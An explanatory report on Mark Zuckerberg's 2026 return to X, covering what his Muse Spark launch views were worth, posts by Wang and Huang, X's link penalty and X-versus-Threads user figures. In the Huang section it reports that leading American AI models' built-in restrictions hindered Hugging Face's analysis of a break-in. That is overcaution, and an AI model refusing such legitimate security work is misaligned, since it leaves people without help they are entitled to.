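At any ordinary advertising price, Musk's "12 million views for free" would be worth tens of thousands of dollars, or possibly a little over a hundred thousand. To be worth $1 million, they would have to sell for $83 per thousand, about 59 times the 2024 figure.

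A launch post can be worth much more than the same exposure would cost as advertising. Axios argued that the most important audience for corporate communications staff is the one most likely to influence headlines, markets and policy, which isn't always the largest. Several news organisations quoted Zuckerberg's thread directly in articles that reached people who never opened X. An advertisement with the same text would have had far less effect, because reporters don't cover a company's purchase of advertising.

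The value of the views to Meta could also depend on how many customers they brought in. If one view in 100,000 led to a developer who spent $1,000 a year with Meta, the 12 million views would have brought in 120 developers and $120,000 in the first year, seven times the views' 2024 advertising value. At a rate of one in a million, Meta would have gained 12 developers and $12,000, less than the advertising value. Meta has not published how many developers came from X, so either rate is possible.

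Meta's shares closed up 4.7% at $631.48 on the day of the thread and rose another 1.25% in after-hours trading, according to Benzinga. Even a tiny fraction of that gain in market value would far exceed any advertising bill, but there is no sound way to attribute any of it to X, for the reasons already given.

There are equally good reasons to put the value lower. An advertiser chooses its audience. Meta could have paid X to show the announcement only to programmers in the United States, who could actually join the API preview. Instead the views came from whoever happened to see the post, and a large part of them must have come from people who could not have bought access if they had wanted to. (Some could still use the free chatbot.)

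Many viewers came for the spectacle. 智东西 mentions users who joked that they hadn't known Zuckerberg had an X account. They were reacting to who had posted, and an advertiser would not pay much for that kind of attention.

An advertiser also has more control than Zuckerberg had over what surrounds its message. On the same day as his thread, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee complained on X that Instagram had opted "EVERYONE with a public account" into one of Meta's new AI features, and explained how to switch it off. Other users tried Muse Spark 1.1 and posted the results. One praised it for recognising from a photograph that some food was unsafe to eat, a test that he said Claude Fable 5 had failed. Another complained that the Meta AI app on his iPad kept crashing and producing garbled text.

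### Who gained

Musk was right if he meant that Meta had received something useful without paying X for it. Zuckerberg had neglected his account for years, yet his few short posts had millions of views within a day. X's ranking system could have buried them, but it evidently showed them to a great many people.

But X did not have to pay for the posts either. It sells advertising around material that people want to look at, and Zuckerberg and everyone who replied to him supplied some of it.

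X probably earned little directly from the episode. If it showed one advertisement for every ten posts and charged the 2024 price of $1.40 per thousand, the 12 million views would have included 1.2 million advertisements, worth about $1,700. Even this overstates the gain, because most of those people would have been on X anyway. The extra money came only from people who opened the app because of Zuckerberg or stayed longer to read the replies.

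The publicity was worth more to X than advertising income. The head of its main competitor had used X to announce a product, an endorsement it could hardly have bought, and Axios later counted this as a "win" for the network. Meta could have bought 12 million views on X at any time for a relatively small sum.

Musk's reply also publicized Grok in articles about Meta's model. To explain the word "jinx", Benzinga and iPhone in Canada both had to tell readers that Musk's company had just released Grok 4.5. The mention in iPhone in Canada worked partly against him, because the article went on to compare the two models' prices and Meta's was lower.

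Musk also had an interest in how people saw the numbers, because he controls X, which earns money from companies that pay to reach its audience. A remark that a rival's announcement had reached 12 million views for free is good advertising for the network, particularly to other chief executives. Some of them might start by posting for free and later pay X to show their posts to more people.

Musk had argued with Meta about this kind of credit before. The News International's *Elon Musk angry at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta for claiming X sales* reports that he accused Meta of "falsely" claiming sales that had come from X. In the same post he pointed to a $7 billion lawsuit in which advertisers alleged that Meta had inflated its ad viewership. His suspicion of figures that a platform publishes about itself was reasonable, and it also applies to the 12 million views, which X counted by its own rules.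 That figure also doesn't show how many of the viewers were people Meta had hoped to reach.

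## What Zuckerberg and Meta posted on X afterwards

Zuckerberg had posted on X about 20 times in the 17 years before 9 July 2026, and he kept using it afterwards. By the end of July he had replied to other people's posts and shared an opinion piece he had written for the Wall Street Journal, and Axios concluded that the launch thread was not a one-off. In September, Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) again named him among the chief executives posting there.

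### Zuckerberg's case for open AI

His later July posts, as far as the press described them, were about how companies should develop AI and who should control it. *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (The News International, 2026) reported that in a single week he released an open letter, published the Wall Street Journal piece and gave an interview to the New York Times, and that he criticised the industry's move towards closed models in all three.

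Zuckerberg wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he did not understand how people could expect AI to "eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance" and still want to build it. He thought wide access to AI would let more people start companies that would hire workers. The interview came out on 29 July, according to Knapp (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*. In it, Zuckerberg complained that other labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and called it "literally impossible" for a single superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to be aligned with everyone at once.

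The open letter is harder to identify because The News International does not say where Zuckerberg published it or whether anyone else signed. It may be the industry letter in favour of open models that Meta signed and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that month. Zuckerberg also posted a note on X by 28 July about Meta's vision for AI and superintelligence, which could have been the letter or an introduction to the opinion piece.

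Zuckerberg followed with a much longer statement on 10 August, which Fortune (2026) put at 6,500 words. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He also wanted the US government to support American open models against Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. Fortune reported that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough for a laptop, on the same day.

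Zuckerberg expected that once models could improve themselves, every competitive lab would have to spend heavily on that process or fall behind. He proposed that Meta, other labs and cloud providers build so much computing capacity that most of it could still serve individual people's goals. He also gave an independent committee of Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, called this a meaningful check but pointed out that Zuckerberg's voting shares effectively let him choose the board.

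Zuckerberg told Heath that he had spent a month or two on the essay and had written the long version before the Wall Street Journal piece. He must have started it between early June and early July, around the time he returned to X or a few weeks earlier. The launch thread and the campaign may have been part of one plan, though neither he nor Meta is known to have said so. He also saw the essay partly as a recruiting pitch, which would have been a good reason to promote it on X, where many AI researchers talk to each other.

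In mid-September Zuckerberg rejected calls for AI companies to slow down together. According to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026), he argued that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make their systems safe.

Meta's October announcements were about products again. On 12 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) presented two new models as the company's most capable so far, built for personal and professional agents. Three days later, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 42 billion of which are active at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it can run on a high-end Apple desktop.

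Zuckerberg said in an early September interview, "I post the same things on Threads and X" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Threads might be bigger than X, says Zuckerberg*). This is the best evidence on whether his X posts also appeared on Threads, although the article's summary is a little weaker, saying that he "frequently" did so. Entries marked "probably" in the table below are based on that remark, and those for October also assume that his habits had not changed since.

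| Date in 2026 | Subject | On X | On Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| July | Replies to other users | Yes | Unknown |
| By 28 July | Note on Meta's vision for AI | Yes | Probably |
| Late July | Wall Street Journal piece | Yes | Probably |
| 10 August | Long essay on AI | Probably | Probably |
| Mid-September | Statement against a joint slowdown | Probably | Probably |
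| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Probably | Probably |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Probably | Probably |

Zuckerberg used the account more in July 2026 than in the whole period from 2010 to 2025, even if we count only the four rows with a firm "yes" for X.

### Links in the replies

When Zuckerberg posted his note about Meta's vision for AI, he put the link in a reply. Many people on X did the same because they believed that X showed posts with outside links to fewer users. A social network has a motive to do this, since a reader who follows a link leaves the site and stops seeing its ads.

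Nikita Bier, who was still X's head of product, answered Zuckerberg publicly, "Hello Mark, you do not need to put the links in replies anymore." He added "Thank you for your attention to this matter", a phrase President Trump often uses to end his posts. Musk then wrote, "We haven't for over a year." Kanchwala reports the exchange in *X Product Head Nikita Bier Confirms Link Penalty Removed*. The ID of Bier's post dates it to 5:30 p.m. New York time on 28 July, and Musk replied within about seven and a half hours.

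If Musk was right, X dropped the penalty before 28 July 2025, around the time Bier joined the company. Users noticed that by writing "anymore", Bier had effectively admitted there had been a penalty. Some complained that X should have told everybody instead of letting them find out from a reply to Zuckerberg.

In 2025 Musk had said that a link posted with little context would still get weak distribution, while a link with a good description or picture would do better. X may therefore show bare links to few people without having a rule against links. Users could reasonably call that a penalty, and Musk could just as reasonably deny that it is one.

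No independent measurement appears to settle the question. Kanchwala reports that some creators planned to keep testing for themselves because X had recently made several other ranking changes with little public explanation. A fair test would need many similar posts, with the link placed at random in either the post or a reply. Comparing one popular post with one unpopular one shows little, since posts differ in many other ways.

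The workaround also hides the link from people who don't open the replies. If 100,000 people see a post and one in ten opens the replies, a link there reaches 10,000 people. A link in the post itself would reach more unless X cut the post's views by over 90%, so the workaround makes sense for someone who mainly wants clicks only if they expect a penalty that severe. Zuckerberg may have cared more about getting the note itself read, in which case avoiding even a small penalty made sense. His use of the workaround also suggests that he, or whoever ran the account for him, had learned how regular users of X try to increase their reach.

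Kanchwala reports no answer from Zuckerberg. After years of insults, Musk was helping to explain to Zuckerberg how to use X, though his remark about links was a comment on Bier's reply. That remark is the last known public exchange on X involving both men up to early December 2026.

### Wang's 300 posts

On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can book flights, shop and send email for its users. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, then promoted it on X far more intensively than Zuckerberg had promoted anything there. Business Insider counted more than 300 posts by Wang in roughly two weeks, including more than 100 in one five-day stretch. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) relayed the count in *Meta首席AI官连发300条推文，为Muse造势并嘲讽对手* (2026).

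Nearly all of the posts were about Muse, and most were memes. Many featured the product's mascot, a soft toy that looks a bit like a smiling sloth. Wang also shared praise from well-known users such as Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe. He mocked competitors, calling the rival agent Instinct "Insect" and making fun of Anthropic's and OpenAI's logos. He said he wrote everything himself, without a social media team.

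Nick Braund, who founded the communications firm Words+Pixels, told Business Insider that Wang's PR felt like the opposite of PR. He thought this was deliberate, and that Wang was trying to make Muse part of internet humour by sounding as little like a company as possible.

Wang's posts typically had at least tens of thousands of views each. If the average was 40,000, then 300 posts had 12 million views, the same as Musk's figure for Zuckerberg's July announcement. But Wang's total would include many more repeat views, because his regular followers could have seen dozens of the posts.

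Wang dared Muse users to save $1,000 with the agent. *Meta's AI chief wants Muse to make you $1,000* (Dina, 2026) reported that many of the replies were from Meta staff and that nobody had independently checked the savings. Muse reached the top of Apple's app store, but it is impossible to tell how much Wang's posts contributed, because Meta could also advertise Muse to the enormous audiences of its own apps.

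During the same two weeks Wang posted nothing on Threads, according to 凤凰网. The press had wrongly reported in July that Zuckerberg passed over Meta's own network, but Wang did so in September for the company's most important new consumer product. Wang is therefore a better example than Zuckerberg of Meta's leaders preferring X for reaching the technology industry. This is still only one man's habit over two weeks, and he may have had more followers on X or enjoyed it more.

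### Huang's first post and the audience on X

Jensen Huang had never posted on X before July 2026. On a Friday late in the month, probably the 24th, he shared the open letter in favour of open AI models, which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and several other companies had signed. He later used the account to promote Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Axios that Huang had made the decision himself. One reason was a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their built-in restrictions hindered the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Huang said at an event run by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that the subject was too important to the industry and the world, "and so I overcame my shyness".

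Nvidia has no social network that competes with X, so nobody could read Huang's choice as a rejection of his own product. He evidently saw some advantage in X itself, which fits Axios's argument that an audience's influence on headlines, markets and policy matters more than its size.

There is good evidence that posts on X can generate headlines. Reporters quoted Zuckerberg's launch thread within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya were among those who responded warmly to Huang's letter. The most striking case came on 8 September, the day Muse launched, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher with no corporate campaign behind him, announced on X that he was resigning and explained his worries about safety. Two days later Axios reported that his post had over 100 million views, more than eight times Musk's figure for Zuckerberg, and had helped to set off intense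 news coverage of the dangers of AI.

There is much less evidence for markets and policy. Meta's share price in July is uninformative, and no established effect of Huang's letter or Zuckerberg's essay on American policy can be traced to a post. The two men's decisions were also not entirely independent. Both were campaigning for open models in the same month, and their companies had signed the same letter, so they wanted to reach mostly the same people.

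Axios also cites politicians, but they use X for a different purpose. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, thanked countries that were helping to fight wildfires. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, posts warnings about extreme weather because he needs to reach as many residents as possible quickly. A better example is Bernard Arnault, head of the luxury group LVMH, who answered a six-part investigation by Le Monde with a humorous post on X and received favourable coverage for it.

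By September John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, had also joined X. Axios compared the network to a group chat for people in AI, but noted that this group makes up a tiny share of its users and was there before Musk bought it.

### The objection to posting there

Executives who post on X share the platform with people who publish racist and xenophobic material, and with Musk, who often uses it to promote his politics and insult his critics. Axios raised this objection in July and called it "the price of admission". Macron and Mamdani evidently think X is worth using anyway, though neither likes Musk.

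Bier defended X as "a reflection of the internet" and said the most outrageous opinions will sometimes spread. This is only partly convincing because X ranks posts, and Bier himself had described how the company changed the ranking to show people more from accounts they follow and that follow them back. Control over the ranking also gives the company some influence over how far a racist post spreads.

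Natalie Cucchiara, a senior vice president at the public-affairs firm Lot Sixteen, told Axios that leaders who join X should be "willing to share observations, engage with others and be comfortable being opinionated", and should sound like themselves without being reckless. Axios said the decision depends on whether an executive's audience is there. That is sensible advice about whether a post will work, but it doesn't address the objection that executives shouldn't support the network at all.

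If an executive announces something only on X, customers, employees and reporters who have left because of its content must go back or rely on others to tell them. Zuckerberg also announced Muse Spark 1.1 on Threads, so nobody needed X to read it. Wang offered no such alternative for his posts about Muse. Posting elsewhere does not address the other half of the objection, because a post that draws readers to X still helps Musk's business.

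## Zuckerberg's explanation and the size of the two platforms

Zuckerberg explained his return to X in a podcast interview with Alex Heath, the journalist who had spoken to Wang before the July launch. They met at Meta's headquarters on Friday 4 September 2026, and Heath released the interview the following Tuesday, the day Meta launched Muse. Anyone could listen to the episode on the usual podcast services, although some coverage said Zuckerberg's answer was not public. The mistake may have come from the episode's web page, Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, which has a long summary that covers Muse, data centres and smart glasses but not the exchange about X.

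Zuckerberg answered that different communities use the two networks and that many AI people he wants to reach are still active on X. According to Hutchinson, he said the aim on social media is to "communicate where people are", and added, "when you post, you probably don't just post in one place". That led to his remark about posting the same things on both networks. Siegler (2026) gives much the same account in *Twitter is Back. Shhh… Magic Dance!* and links to Heath's X post about the interview. The post's ID number dates it to 6:03 p.m. New York time on the day of release.

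This explanation fits most of what Zuckerberg did. Nearly everything he is known to have posted on X since July was about AI, and he began only when Meta had an API to sell to the public.

Zuckerberg's stated reason does not explain why he waited until 2026. Meta also wanted developers to use Llama 4 when it released the model in April 2025, and many of them were on X, but he posted nothing there. Perhaps paying customers seemed worth more effort than people downloading a free model. Threads had also grown a lot by 2026, so posting on a competitor's network may have become less embarrassing for him.

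Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in making his return sound routine. In the same interview he said Threads was "either bigger than X at this point" or would be very soon. This is a reason to look for independent evidence that the AI community is on X, though it doesn't make his explanation false.

### Where people in AI post

There seems to be no published survey of where AI researchers, developers and journalists post. The available evidence is testimony, mostly from technology writers who returned to X in the summer and autumn of 2026 or argued with those who did.

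Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, had left X but announced in early October that he was going back. *Watching X* (Reece, 2026) quotes his explanation that people working on AI products and policy refuse to leave X "no matter how bad it gets". Newton expected the next year to be decisive for AI regulation, and he wrote that trying to influence the debate from outside X felt like "fighting with both hands tied behind my back".

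A week later, the subtitle of Newton's *X's reverse eternal September* (2026) described X as a former "global town square" that had come to feel "more like a clubhouse". If so, X could have been losing members of the general public and still been a good place to launch a product for programmers.

Manton Reece wrote that the AI community on X was growing, and his view carries more weight than most because it goes against his interests. He runs Micro.blog, a blogging service that promotes the open web as an alternative to networks like X, and he thinks X is doomed in the long run. In July he had considered letting Micro.blog users send their posts to X automatically, but he dropped the idea after complaints. By October he regretted that decision.

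Federico Viticci and John Voorhees of MacStories, a website about apps and Apple, returned to X during the summer. They said they did it for the business, according to Reece's *MacStories and X* (2026). In response, some readers unfollowed Viticci or cancelled paid memberships. The two men probably foresaw at least some of this, so they must have thought the audience was worth having.

Several of these writers also describe hostility to AI on other networks. Mike Masnick of Techdirt wrote that people he knew had abandoned Bluesky for X because any mention of the AI agents they used at work brought "hate and ridicule". *X Once Again Marks the Spot* (Gruber, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Bluesky and Mastodon. This would explain why someone who likes AI tools might avoid those two networks, but it isn't a reason to avoid Threads.

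Gruber finds Threads boring. He says it has a lot of "activity" but little "action", and that he sees more interesting posts on X than on Threads, Bluesky and Mastodon combined. He also follows hundreds of accounts that post only on X, including those of Apple executives. Siegler thinks Threads handled news badly for years, showing people three-day-old posts while X filled up with breaking news, but he says it is far better now. Such delays would hurt a model launch because rankings can change quickly. Grok 4.5, for example, held first place on the Vals AI legal test for only about a day.

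Habit probably matters as much as the quality of either product. A researcher who moves to Threads alone loses the replies of colleagues who stay on X, so each has a reason to stay even if they would all prefer another platform. Threads can add 100 million users without changing this, unless they include those colleagues.

All this testimony comes from a fairly small circle of people who read and quote one another. Morehead (2026), who left X almost two years earlier and doesn't regret it, agrees in *Returning to X?* that Newton, Gruber and the developer Marco Arment returned mainly for conversation about AI and technology. This supports Zuckerberg's explanation and comes from someone who dislikes X, but he is describing the same few people.

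Judging a network by one's own feed is also unreliable because feeds are personalized. Birchler (2026), in *X has all the jerks*, quotes the blogger Lex Friedman's complaint that Gruber's experience of X "is not representative of everyone's". Birchler rarely opens X, yet found that it showed him almost nothing but developer tools and design. A ranking system can fill one person's feed with programmers whether the network has 50,000 of them or five million. These reports therefore show that X has enough AI people for a lively conversation, but not that it has more of them than Threads.

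The timing is also a problem because most of these people were writing in August or later, after Zuckerberg and Huang had begun posting. Some may have returned partly because well-known executives had. But Reece said in August that he had been watching X all year and was increasingly confident of new growth there, especially around AI. Axios reported in September that people who make AI news often debate it on X, and sometimes break it there, before the rest of the media catch up.

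Zuckerberg's claim about the AI community is plausible and well supported by anecdote, but nobody can put a number on it without a proper count. It would not be hard to check how many researchers with papers at a large machine-learning conference, and how many maintainers of popular AI software, had posted on each network in the past month.

### How many people use X and Threads

Each company chooses when to publish its figures, and the figures rarely measure the same thing. Meta reports monthly active users of Threads, the people who use it at least once in a given month. In May 2026, SpaceX gave two user totals for X in the prospectus for its share sale. Hutchinson (2026), in *Threads reaches 500 million user milestone*, treats the more recent total as monthly active users, but Ehsan (2026), in *Meta's Threads Now Has More Monthly Users Than X*, points out that the prospectus does not define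 "users". The Threads figure for December 2025 comes from Heath's *What's next for Threads* (2025).

| Date | X | Threads | Source and definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–21 September 2025 | 130.1 million | 130.2 million | Outside estimate of daily mobile users |
| October 2025 | 124.7 million | 128.2 million | Outside estimate of daily mobile users |
| December 2025 | 520 million | 400 million | X: SpaceX prospectus, "users" undefined. Threads: monthly active users |
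| March 2026 | 550 million | No figure | SpaceX prospectus, "users" undefined |
| 16 June 2026 | No figure | 500 million | Meta, monthly active users |
| September 2026 | Decline in the EU | Larger than X, or about to be | X: its own report on EU usage. Threads: Zuckerberg on Heath's podcast |
| 21 October 2026 | No figure | Larger than X | Zuckerberg to investors, monthly active users, no number given |

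The prospectus figures are lower than the 600 million monthly users X had often claimed. They are also more trustworthy, because a company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus.

On 21 October Zuckerberg told investors, "Threads has now overtaken X in monthly actives." Meta published no new total to support this. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said the time each person spent on Threads had grown by more than 20% in a year, but that does not measure how many people used it.

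He could easily have been right. Threads had 400 million monthly users in mid-December and 500 million in mid-June. If it gained those 100 million at a steady rate and kept growing at that rate, it would have passed 550 million in mid-September, soon after Zuckerberg spoke to Heath. But Threads may have reached 400 million well before December, which would mean it was growing more slowly and needed longer. If X was shrinking, Threads would have needed less time. X had reported another fall in EU usage shortly before the interview, though that doesn't show that its usage was falling worldwide.

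Meta knows how many people use Threads but has no access to X's internal records, so Zuckerberg must have relied on outside estimates or X's own statements for X's numbers. If SpaceX's "users" and Meta's "monthly actives" are defined differently, comparing them could give the wrong answer even if both numbers are accurate.

Someone who opens an app once in a month also adds as much to a monthly count as someone who uses it all day. This matters for Threads because Meta promotes it heavily on its other platforms. In December 2025, Heath reported that those platforms were still the main source of Threads' growth, with Instagram and Facebook showing people Threads posts chosen for them. Some of the people who arrive this way will become regular users, while others will leave after looking at one post.

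Daily figures avoid part of this problem, but the result depends on the device. In October 2025 Threads was slightly ahead on phones. On the web, X had 141.7 million daily users and Threads had 7.6 million, according to the estimates Ehsan cites. Adding phone and web users would double-count people who use both. But X must have had at least 141.7 million daily users in total, since that many used its website. Threads had at most 135.8 million, the total if nobody used both its app and its website. By these estimates X was still the larger network on an average day, provided the web figures cover the same month and count people rather than visits.

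That margin is too small to rely on. Heath gives 150 million daily users for Threads in December 2025, about 10% more than the highest total consistent with the October estimates. Threads may have grown in those two months, or the outside estimates may have been too low. Either is enough to reverse the ranking of the two platforms.

X's advertising revenue is a useful check on its size, because advertisers pay for what they think they are getting. The press widely takes one line in SpaceX's accounts to be this revenue. It fell from $426 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $367 million in the same quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, which began just before Zuckerberg's return, it was $538 million, up 18% from a year earlier, though the total for the first nine months was still about 6% lower than in 2025. X's business was evidently not collapsing in the autumn, whatever had happened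 to its user count. Meta's accounts show no measurable revenue from Threads.

### Musk's falling likes

A dispute in October raised a different doubt, about how much of the activity on X comes from people. Ukraine struck data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex three times in one week. The following Monday, 12 October, President Volodymyr Zelensky said there were now fewer Russian bots, or automated accounts, on social media. The same day, the YouTuber Zack Nelson posted a screenshot of a Musk post with only 4,900 likes and suggested that Musk had lost his bots.

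Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Eyebrows Raise When Elon Musk's Twitter Engagement Shrivels*, thought the theory sounded far-fetched, but found the recent average of Musk's likes suspicious enough to take it seriously. A more ordinary explanation is that X may have been showing Musk's posts to fewer people, which would reduce his likes. Gruber had written the day before that X no longer pushed Musk's posts into his feed, as it once had every time he looked. Birchler had also noticed the ranking improve over several months. A gradual change in ranking would not produce a sudden drop in one week, but X could have made a sharper change at about the same time.

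An outsider can't tell from the number of likes which explanation is right, because X publishes only the totals and not which accounts it suspects of being automated. View counts have the same limitation, since they could include views by bots that X hasn't detected. Nobody has produced evidence that bots inflated the 12 million views of Zuckerberg's announcement, but neither that figure nor the 550 million "users" in the prospectus has been independently verified.

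### Total users and the intended audience

Where Meta should announce an API depends on how many potential customers use each network and what share of them see the post. Even accurate user counts don't measure this, because most people on either network will never write a program that uses an API.

Suppose a company is announcing a tool for programmers and can post on two networks. Every number in this table is invented.

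| Invented example | Larger network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 600 million | 500 million |
| Views of the announcement | 15 million | 10 million |
| Programmers who might buy the tool | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Share of them who see the post | 10% | 10% |
| Possible buyers reached | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The larger network has 600 million users to the smaller one's 500 million and produces 50% more views, but the smaller one reaches three times as many possible buyers. If programmers were equally common on both, the larger network would reach 20% more buyers. The smaller one reaches more if programmers' share of its users is over 1.2 times their share on the larger network.

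A company that can post on both networks does not have to choose. If 4,000 of the possible buyers in the example see the announcement on both, posting on both reaches 36,000 people (10,000 plus 30,000, minus the 4,000 counted twice). A company that already uses the larger network gains 26,000 by adding the smaller one, and copying the text across takes a minute.

Zuckerberg was in much the same position. He was going to post on Threads anyway, so adding X was worthwhile if it reached even a modest number of AI developers who missed his posts on Threads. That could be true even if Threads had twice as many users as X, so his statement that Threads had overtaken X is consistent with his decision to keep posting on X.

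The worldwide totals were an especially poor guide to Meta's possible customers in July, when only developers in the United States could join the API preview. Ehsan cites estimates that X had 21.4 million daily mobile users in the United States and Threads had 16.6 million, so X was 29% larger there despite being smaller on phones worldwide. X's very large lead on the web may matter too, since programmers work at computers. The US and web figures are better guides than a global count, though most of the people they cover are not programmers.

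A direct comparison would need figures for the same announcement on both networks. No view count is known for the Threads post of 9 July to compare with Musk's 12 million, and no published figures show how many people clicked through to Meta's developer site from either post. View counts for both would help only a little, because each company uses its own definition of a view.

The July announcement would also be a poor test of the two platforms, even with complete figures. On X it was Zuckerberg's first post in three years and Musk replied to it, while on Threads it was another post by the platform's owner. A later announcement, such as Muse Wonder in October, would be fairer because the novelty of his return to X had worn off by then. Meta could put a different sign-up link in each post and track how many developers arrived through each and how much they spent.
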